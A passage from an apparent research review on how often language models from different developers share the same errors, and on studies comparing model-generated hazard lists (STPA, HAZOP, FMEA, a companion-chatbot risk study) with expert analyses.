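Models from different developers often give similar answers, which makes pooling their answers less reliable only when the models are wrong together. Researchers can count these shared errors only if they know the right answers, so most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, labelling tasks and forecasts of events whose outcomes are now known.

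### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly using data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

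When two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Random choice is a low baseline, though. Test writers include wrong options that look right, and people answering independently can choose the same one. If 70% of the people who miss a question choose one wrong option and 15% choose each of the other two, two people's wrong answers will match about 54% of the time. The leaderboards contain no human answers, so the excess over 33% doesn't show how much more alike models' errors are than people's.

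Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair faced the same tempting options. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression estimates a match rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two average models. Having the same developer adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, high accuracy adds about five points, a shared developer nearly seven and a shared base architecture nearly eight. Choosing models from different developers therefore makes their errors somewhat more independent, but accurate models tend to share mistakes even when their developers differ. Errors in the answer keys may contribute, since the leaderboard would then count accurate models' agreement on the right answer as a shared mistake.

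Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which resembles a merged list because an applicant needs only one firm to offer an interview. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm ranked them with a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected by every firm, so not all of the 20% reflects shared error.

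### Panels of judges

The nine judges that Kohli found equivalent to 2.18 independent ones came from seven model families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Of 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine judges got 290 right and all nine got 51 wrong. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair, on average.

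Kohli repeated the test on a second collection of sentence pairs (SNLI) and on a task with two possible explanations to choose between (AlphaNLI).

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Vote expected from independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
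| Effective number for ten people (estimated) | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The expected accuracy in the third row already accounts for some items being harder than others for people. Using judges from different developers did little to prevent shared errors. On the first task, the three most correlated pairs of judges all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

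Kohli estimated the last row by drawing ten labels for each item at random from the pool of 100, not by observing panels of people. On this estimate, people seem about twice as independent as models. The human panel has one more member than the model panel, but this makes little difference, since ten models with the same average correlation would still count as only 2.2. A bigger problem is that the same 100 people also define the right answer. If most of them misread a sentence, their mistake becomes the correct label, and a model that reads it properly is marked wrong. Random drawing also hides any tendency of particular people to misread sentences in the same way. The comparison shows that individual people depart from the majority view less predictably than models do, but not that people share fewer blind spots.

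Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a higher effective number, 3.51, for ten judges that chose the better of two answers. The judges were five small open-weight models, each given two different prompts, and their errors correlated at 0.21 on average. They were right only about 63% of the time on a task where tossing a coin gives 50%, so random mistakes may be part of why they look more independent than Kohli's panel. Random mistakes lower the correlation without adding any information, which is why ten tossed coins would count as ten independent judges.

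The researchers also tested much stronger models on a shared set of 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| All six strong models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

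Ties count as wrong in the last column, which hurts the panel of ten most. The three strong models from different companies were the most accurate group and the most correlated. With an average error rate of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the pairs. A correlation of 0.56 raises that to about 5%.

The errors of strong and small models were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding the five small models to the six strong ones therefore roughly doubled the effective number, from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of answers, those three models averaged only 71% accuracy individually. The mixed panel's vote was right on 71% of these pairs, compared with 68% for the three models' vote. The difference was about ten pairs, so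 it is only weak evidence that weaker but different models help more when the strong ones often fail together.

### Why lower correlation may not mean fewer shared errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two causes of joint failure. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors correlate at r, then:

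chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors correlate at 0.36, both are wrong on the same 9.8% of questions. Replacing one with an equally accurate model whose errors correlate at 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. A replacement with that same correlation that is wrong on 25% of questions lowers it only to 9.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same thing when 15 open-weight models assessed true and false claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families accepted slightly more false claims than pairs from the same family (8.9% versus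 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

Error correlation depends more on model family in some settings. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, so most of the correlation remained even between families. By a measure based on eigenvalues, the effective number of models was 2.86.

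### Questions that every model gets wrong

The closest counterpart to a shared omission is a question that every model in a pool gets wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models don't determine the share of such questions. For example, suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions, and their mistakes follow one of two patterns.

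| Question | Wrong models (no shared failure) | Wrong models (one shared failure) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | none | A, B and C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two questions, each pair of models is wrong together on one, and all the pairwise correlations are zero. But in one pattern every question gets a correct answer from at least one model, while in the other a quarter of the questions get none. If the questions were failure modes and a mistake meant leaving one off a list, the merged list would be complete in the former case and would miss a failure mode in the latter.

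Chen collected answers from up to 67 models by 21 providers, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model right | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

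All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a fuller version that used every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The gap between the predicted and observed rates grew as Chen added models, because the predicted rate kept falling while some problems remained unsolved by any model. These estimates rest on few cases. The 5.2% is 17 problems (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and all 18 models failed on only five programming problems.

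### Separating knowledge from lucky guesses

The science questions had four options, and 52 blind guessers would almost never all miss the right one, so the perfect joint coverage there could arise by chance. The same problem affects *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, about the rate expected from blind guessing.

On five of the 305 questions, no model was right. On another 22, only one to three models were right, fewer than the average of 3.75 expected from blind guessing. If the correct answers to those 22 are treated as guesses, the share of questions that some model could answer falls from 98.4% to 91.1%, barely above the best model's 90.5%.

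The lower figure is only a rough correction. Luck may also have produced some of the right answers on questions that four or more models got right. But models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they were not guessing blindly, and lucky right answers are rarer than blind guessing would produce. Some of the isolated right answers on the 22 questions may therefore reflect real knowledge that a vote would discard.

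The five questions that no model answered correctly aren't all evidence of a common gap in knowledge. In two of them, the right option was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a concrete answer instead. Of the other three, one depended on a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine.

Removing the answer options is a better way to deal with guessing. Chen asked 79 of the science questions again as open questions. At least one model had answered each question correctly when the options were given, but without them all the models got the same ten wrong (12.7%, with a confidence interval of 6.2% to 22.0%). The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%, and the average from 66% to 51%.

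Less lucky guessing may not explain the whole change, because a model may also recognise the right answer among listed options even if it would not have produced that answer unprompted. Grading errors could also have contributed. Five language models graded the open answers, and although they agreed well with one another, they could all have rejected the same correct answer. Whether luck or recognition explains more of the difference matters little for hazard lists, since a request for failure modes gives the model no options to guess from or recognise.

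Keeping every model's answer still has a clear advantage over relying on the best model when there are no answer options to guess from. On the open science questions, the best model missed 23% and the whole pool missed 12.7%. On the mathematics problems, which also had no options, the figures were 16.4% and 5.2%. Asking the best model several times might have achieved some of this gain with less computation, and someone still has to pick out the right answers.

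Chen tested majority voting with all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was about two percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on an easy mixture of tests, and ten points less accurate on a harder one. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. When Chen instead chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples of the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for samples of the same model and 0.42 for the different models.

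### Forecasts and the outcome that everyone shares

Lucky guesses are less of a problem with forecasts, because researchers can score the probability a model gives. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

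An early study raised hopes that a crowd of models could replace a crowd of people. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to forecast 31 questions from a public tournament that began in October 2023. The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median human forecast, from a field of 925 people. The difference was not significant, but with 31 questions the test could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08. That is more than the gap between the model crowd and someone who always says 50%. GPT-4 alone did better than the model crowd, at 0.15, so there was no clear sign that the crowd improved on its best member.

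In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models make the same forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, settled between 2019 and 2025. On average, the errors of two models correlated at 0.77. By Kish's formula, the three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that number above 1.3. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was almost the same after Spiro removed the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence.

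The correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence that the models reason alike, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and two forecasts of the same event share the outcome. If two people each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, their errors would correlate at 0.75 even though their forecasts were unrelated. The shared outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast adds a variance of 1/12, so the correlation is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12). The effective number of 1.2 is still a fair guide to how little averaging would reduce the error, but part of that error is uncertainty about the future that no independent forecaster could remove.

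Spiro contrasts the models' correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from Mannes and colleagues (2014). Those people did not answer the Metaculus questions. Anyone who did would also be forecasting the same outcomes, so a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions, with the correlation calculated the same way. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and worked only from each question's title and background, without searching for news. The correlation between current models that do search could be higher or lower.

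A shared leaning towards "yes" is better evidence of a common error. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance that events would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models Schoenegger and colleagues tested gave an average forecast of 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. If a safety team averages several models' estimates of how likely a failure is, the result could therefore be too high.

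### When a different model improves the pool

Newer models have not made simple averaging reliable. Douven collected forecasts from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without web search. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always forecasting 50%. A regression that learned a weight for each model from older questions scored 0.241, only just better than always forecasting 50%. Models whose errors were less correlated with the rest tended to get larger weights, while a model's own accuracy was almost unrelated to its weight. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. This method needs enough settled questions to learn the weights.

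Aitchison and colleagues had more success with models that received background research on each question. They used 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, scored so that a forecast of 50% earns no points and perfect foresight earns 100. Each team consisted of five forecasts drawn from a pool of five models, with at most three from any one model, which allows 101 teams. The best team used two forecasts from a model the researchers had fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

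Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but the best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower. Leaving out the fine-tuned model lowered the score by about 0.6 points. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Grok 4's forecasts differed more from theirs.

Each model could supply at most three of a team's five forecasts, so the 101 teams don't test drawing all five from a single model. A separate analysis partly addresses this. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, chose the best team and measured its score on the same 113 questions, which inflates that score. They give no confidence intervals and regard the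 ranking of the models' contributions as more reliable than their sizes.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that diversity mattered less when models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of different models correlated at 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two answers from the same model. Thirty answers from different models therefore count as 1.65 independent answers, while thirty from the same model count as 1.10. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

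The results are consistent if we account for the models' accuracy. Aitchison and colleagues' five models scored within a few points of one another, so including a model with different errors did little to lower the team's accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models varied widely in accuracy, and the weak models in a mixture usually hurt its performance more than their different errors helped. When a pool has to produce a single number, a model with different errors is worth adding if it is nearly as accurate as the others.

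### What shared errors imply for open lists

That condition is less strict for a merged list, because a mediocre contributor can't outvote a good one. The small judges that Hossain and colleagues tested would be poor voters on their own, but their errors were largely unrelated to those of the strong models. If the same is true of omissions, a weaker model could add failure modes that several strong models leave out, though it would probably also add more bad entries.

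Strong models from different companies made many of the same errors in tests, labelling and judging. This should carry over to some extent to listing failure modes, so a safety team has no good reason to treat lists from GPT, Claude and Gemini as three independent searches. If all three models lack the same knowledge, none of them can list the failure modes that depend on it.

The size of an error correlation measured on single-answer tests does not apply to lists of failure modes, because a model drawn to a wrong answer can still include the right one in a list. Suppose the chatbot team asks two models for the single most harmful failure, and the right answer is the closure of the service. If both name leaked conversations, they have made the same error. If asked for ten failures each, both might include the closure, perhaps in eighth place.

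Good results on closed questions can also hide shared omissions. Every model might answer "yes" when asked whether closing the service could harm lonely users, even if none of them would list that harm unprompted. Accuracy fell when Chen removed the options from the science questions, which suggests that the gap between recognising and producing an answer can be large. A team therefore can't establish coverage by asking models whether each known failure mode is real.

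Medical diagnosis comes closer to the task of listing failure modes, because a doctor can name several possible conditions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and five language models. Groups that included both did better than physicians or models alone on measures such as how often the correct diagnosis was in the top five. This suggests that people and models leave out different diagnoses. But each case had only one correct diagnosis, whereas a product can have dozens of failure modes.

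To measure shared omissions directly, researchers need a set of failure modes established independently of the models' lists and a record of which models listed each one. They can then count the failure modes that no model listed, without computing pairwise correlations.

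## Studies of models that list hazards and AI risks

Some researchers have compared models' hazard lists with lists that people wrote independently. Zhou and colleagues did this for a companion chatbot. Other researchers have tested models on the formal methods that engineers use for vehicles, medical devices and chemical plants.

### Simulated stakeholders for a companion chatbot

The human list came from eight workshops with 45 AI practitioners, including software developers, AI auditors, psychology researchers and advocates for vulnerable groups. Each workshop had four to seven participants, lasted 105 minutes and began without a list of risks. Together, the practitioners named 244 distinct risks.

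Zhou and colleagues' system produces its list in three stages. The first stage identifies whose points of view to consider, starting with developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. A model answers as each role and names others who affect the chatbot or are affected by it. The software merges roles with nearly identical embeddings and repeats the process until no new roles appear or it reaches a set number of rounds. This process added parents and clinical pharmacists.

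In the second stage, the system links the roles and generates risks. Each role is linked to the roles that recommended it, and the instance playing it reads the risks those roles listed in the previous round. The software removes weak links and loops. The researchers preferred a "small-world" network, in which closely related roles form clusters and a few links connect the clusters, but they also tried a hierarchy and random links.

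The third stage ranks the risks by the network positions of the roles that listed them. Degree centrality is based on how many links a role has. Betweenness centrality is based on how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others, so it is higher for roles that connect separate groups. A risk's score is the sum of the centrality scores of all the roles that listed it. A risk therefore tends to rank higher when many roles list it, and even a serious risk tends to rank low if only one poorly connected role lists it.

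Five AI ethics specialists rated the risks. They rated novelty, meaning how creative and non-obvious a risk was, on a three-point scale that the researchers converted to five points. A combined score averages the ratings for plausibility, likelihood, severity, clarity and specificity to companion chatbots.

| Method | Novelty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one request | 2.32 | 3.29 |
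| Several agents without a designed network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Small-world network, about 30 fixed roles | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Random network, expanded from five roles | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small-world network, expanded from five roles | 3.48 | 3.99 |
| The same network, ranked by degree | 3.18 | 4.05 |

All the network rows except the last use betweenness for the ranking. The best network scored about 1.2 points higher for novelty than a single model and 0.5 points higher than agents without a designed network. Half a point on the converted scale is about a quarter of a point on the scale the raters used.

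Most of the gain came from adding roles. Five linked instances with fixed roles scored about the same for novelty as one model. Expanding the set of roles added 1.12 points, while using a small-world network instead of a random one added 0.26, and ranking by betweenness instead of degree added 0.30. This fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that varied personas broaden a pool of product ideas. But more roles also mean more instances, and so more risks to select the best from. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the network with an equal number of isolated sessions using a plain prompt, so some of the gain could come from extra sampling. They also report no significance tests for these scores.

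### What the novelty scores leave out

Zhou and colleagues used embeddings to find the five system outputs closest to each of the 244 practitioner risks, then checked these pairs by hand. They found that 108 of the practitioner risks (44%) matched at least one output, and used only these matched risks in the evaluation. Each output seems to have received the ratings of the practitioner risk it matched.

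A risk that none of the 45 practitioners had listed therefore couldn't contribute to the novelty score, even if it was serious and an instance had thought of it. The result shows that the network ranked less obvious risks highly among those that people had also listed, not that it discovered risks that people miss. One of the top-rated examples, a user's unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, was already in the research literature, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

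The same filter removes bad entries, because invented or meaningless outputs usually match no practitioner's risk, while those that do match one are likely to be plausible. The finding that novelty rose without a loss of plausibility is therefore weak evidence of how many bad entries a reviewer would have to read.

An average over matched risks also does not measure how many risks a method found. If one method matches ten risks, three with a novelty of 5 and seven with a novelty of 2, its average is 2.9. A second method that matches only two risks, both with a novelty of 4, averages 4.0, although the first method found a greater number of highly novel risks.

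For a team that pools lists, the 44% is more useful than the novelty scores because it measures coverage. Together, the systems' outputs missed 136 of the practitioners' 244 risks. That count may be too high, because a paraphrase that ranked sixth or lower by embedding similarity never reached the human check. Some of the practitioners' risks may also be trivial or mistaken.

The 44% is hard to interpret because two figures are missing. The first is the share of each workshop's risks that the other seven workshops also listed. If human groups overlap by only 40%, 44% is a good result for a model. The second is the number of valid risks that the systems listed and no practitioner did. Without it, readers can't tell how many more risks people and models would find together than people would alone. The researchers also don't divide the 108 matches by method, so the 44% doesn't show whether the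 network covered more of the practitioners' list than one model did.

### Using the list to start a human discussion

Zhou and colleagues intend their system to prepare for human workshops, not replace them, and they tested it in that role. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and formed 11 teams. Five teams received a report with 20 of the practitioners' highly ranked risks, and six received one with 20 risks from the small-world network. Every team then drew a Futures Wheel, a diagram of the direct consequences of something, the consequences of those, and so on for three layers.

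| Average per team | Practitioners' risks | Network's risks |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the network's report listed more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 compared with 2.4) but slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 compared with 1.5).

The difference may come from how the risks were worded. Many of the network's entries describe a specific event, such as the chatbot missing signs that a user is in danger, so it is easy to ask what would happen next. Several of the practitioners' entries are abstract, such as "Difficulties in legislating effectively". Rewriting both reports in the same style would have separated the effect of wording from that of content. With only 11 teams, a few talkative groups could also account for much of the difference.

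The trial counted the risks each team listed but did not count the distinct risks across teams. All six teams in one group started from the same report, which might have made each team's list longer but the lists more alike. An organization that merges the results of several workshops would need to know whether this happened.

### Comparisons with experts on STPA

Engineers have formal methods for finding hazards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that must not occur and a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every control action, such as a command to brake, the analyst then considers four ways it could be unsafe:

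- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's analyses of two systems, an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system that manages electricity demand, with published expert analyses. They asked ChatGPT for the whole analysis in a single request, step by step, or step by step with experts correcting each answer before asking for the next.

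The expert analysis listed four unsafe versions of the brake command. The single request missed two of them: braking without a collision risk, and braking for too long or too short a time. Qi and colleagues report that both step-by-step procedures found everything in the expert lists and more, and the one with expert corrections found the most.

However, the researchers matched items generously. In the step-by-step procedure without corrections, ChatGPT listed five unsafe braking actions, which concerned late, excessive, insufficient and unnecessary braking. None mentioned how long the braking lasted, but the researchers counted the expert item about duration as found. By a stricter standard, ChatGPT still missed one of the four expert items.

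Answers also varied when the researchers repeated or reworded a question, and the number of hazards listed sometimes changed. The researchers did not measure how much the lists overlapped.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues asked the model about 38 control actions in the electricity system, using three prompts. The first was a plain question. The second added general advice, such as telling the model that it was a safety expert. The third, the STPA prompt, named the four ways an action can be unsafe and asked for the context and resulting hazard. Compared with the plain question, the STPA prompt raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points but did not significantly change their number. It produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than the general prompt.

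*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI-written analyses can narrow what human reviewers look for, summarizes two studies. Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. Diemert and Weber (2023) found useful information in 64% of a model's answers about hazards. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an answer can contain useful information and still need correction.

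Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA without expert help. They also tried the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's, but both models' analyses had weaknesses.

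### HAZOP, FMEA and the problem of plausible text

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines a plant section by section. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to describe possible deviations, then look for the causes and consequences of each. For example, "no flow" in a cooling pipe might overheat the reactor.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same plant diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model. They compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models had similarity scores above 86%, yet only 19–37% of the accident scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, but even if 37% were valid, that would have been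 only about 13.

Similar wording is poor evidence that a model has found the same hazards as the experts, because two entries may differ only in whether a valve is open or closed, and that can decide whether the accident is possible. The models also all listed mostly procedural safeguards, such as instructions for operators, instead of a range of protective measures, so pooling the four worksheets would have done little to correct that imbalance.

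In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists how each of a product's parts or functions could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set priorities. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 list failure modes and fill in FMEA tables for six consumer products that had been recalled, including window blinds, fire extinguishers and bath toys. Product-safety professionals then judged the results.

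ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failure modes and safeguards than at the rest of the assessment. The professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish, and some of its answers contained errors and inconsistencies. Collier and colleagues saw similar strengths and weaknesses in a sample of other models. A survey about the quality of a list can identify bad entries but is less suited to finding omissions. The products' recall records would have allowed a direct test for omissions, for example by checking whether ChatGPT mentioned that window-blind cords can strangle children.

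Many of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so the hazards that current models list are probably valid more often. Better accuracy alone would not make their omissions less alike, since accurate models from different companies often make strongly correlated errors.

### How STPA forces every slot to be filled

A model asked to list hazards can stop once its answer looks reasonable. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* argues that such prompts don't suit safety engineering, partly because the answers often lack a consistent structure. One remedy is to divide the analysis into slots that the model must fill one by one.

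Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method. A model first lists the losses and hazards and describes the control structure. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with a specific unsafe action or explain why that type doesn't apply, so it can't omit a type by accident.

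Suppose the companion chatbot's control diagram includes the action "refer the user to a crisis line". The software would create four slots, and a model might fill them as follows:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The chatbot doesn't refer a suicidal user |
| Given when unsafe | It refers a user who only wanted to talk, who then stops confiding in anyone |
| Wrong time or order | It refers the user only after an hour of conversation |
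| Stopped too soon or lasted too long | It ends the conversation before the user has reached the crisis line |

A free-form list would probably include the failure in the first row. The failure in the last row is easier to overlook, and a slot for duration makes the model address it. In Qi and colleagues' study, a separate duration slot would have prompted ChatGPT for the kind of braking failure it left out.

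Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five companies' models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. They report between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Every control action has four slots, and these totals seem to include slots that the model marked as not applicable, because the tool writes one safety constraint for each applicable slot and there are fewer constraints than unsafe actions. Dividing a total by four therefore gives the number of control actions in that model's control structure.

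| Model | Control actions (calculated) | Reported unsafe control actions | Safety constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 45 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 63 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 101 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46 | 183 | 177 |

The fourfold gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore arose before the software created any slots. Both models had to consider all four types for every action they listed, but Claude Sonnet 4 listed about four times as many actions. It may have split some actions into several smaller ones, so its list did not necessarily cover four times as many hazards. The study had no expert analysis to compare the lists with.

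### What a missing part of the diagram does to the list

Forcing a model to fill every slot does not cover parts of the system that are missing from the diagram. When Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the emergency brake's control structure, it included the sensors, controller, brake actuator and vehicle, but left out the driver and the surroundings. An analyst who followed that diagram would create no slots for the driver's actions, such as pressing the accelerator while the system is braking. ChatGPT had named drivers' over-reliance on the system as a hazard one step earlier, so it had relevant information that it did not use in the diagram.

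The analysis of the companion chatbot could have the same problem. If the diagram contains only the chatbot, the user and a moderation team, no slot will cover the closure of the service. Adding the company as a controller, with "close the service" as one of its actions, makes the failure hard to miss, because filling in the timing slot means considering closure without warning.

Omissions from the diagram are also harder to notice than omissions from a free-form list. A table with every slot filled looks complete, and software can confirm that each unsafe action has a linked hazard and a safety constraint. But these checks only show that the model finished analyzing the diagram it was given. When several instances work from the same diagram, their analyses all have the same gaps. A team that wants varied lists should have separate people or models draw the control structure, then merge the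 diagrams before anyone fills in the slots.

### Whether repeated runs give the same hazards

Tetteh and colleagues repeated the analyses for four of the five models, using three random seeds at a temperature of zero. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the number of unsafe control actions was at most 12% of the average. The exception was DeepSeek V3 on the drone, at 24%. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number each time.

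Two lists of 150 unsafe actions could have every item in common or none, so a stable count doesn't show that the lists have the same content. The researchers also checked whether the runs mentioned the same themes from a set of 29. Agreement ranged from 0.48 to 1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the themes are broad and software detects them by keywords, so two runs could mention the same themes while describing different failures.

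The repeats are also of limited use for judging pooling, because a temperature of zero keeps the differences between runs small. A team that pools lists needs to know how many new hazards another run adds at ordinary temperatures.

### How much two models' lists overlap

Among these studies, only Tetteh and colleagues measured how much models' lists overlap. Their tool originally compared items by label, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. They changed it to compare the words in each entry. The software removes common words such as "the", then divides the number of distinct words that two entries share by the number of distinct words across both. It pairs the best matches and accepts those that score at least 0.4. As a check, they also paired entries by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.5.

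The comparison covers GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which analysed the researchers' own tool under five sets of instructions. The match rate is the number of matched pairs divided by the length of the longer list.

| Type of entry | Matched by words | Matched by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
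| Safety constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

The embedding method found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than word matching, except for controllers, whose names are short. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that word matching undercounts paraphrases. For example, it would not match "hackers publish private conversations" with "a data breach exposes chat logs", which have no words in common.

The embedding figures are probably too high, and the researchers treat them as an upper bound. With a threshold as low as 0.5, the method can pair different failures of the same system. Word matching can make the same mistake. After very common words are removed, "The chatbot does not refer a user in crisis to a helpline" and "The chatbot refers a user in crisis to a helpline too late" share four of their seven distinct words. Their score of 0.57 is high enough that the tool could pair them, although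 they belong in different STPA slots and may need different safeguards.

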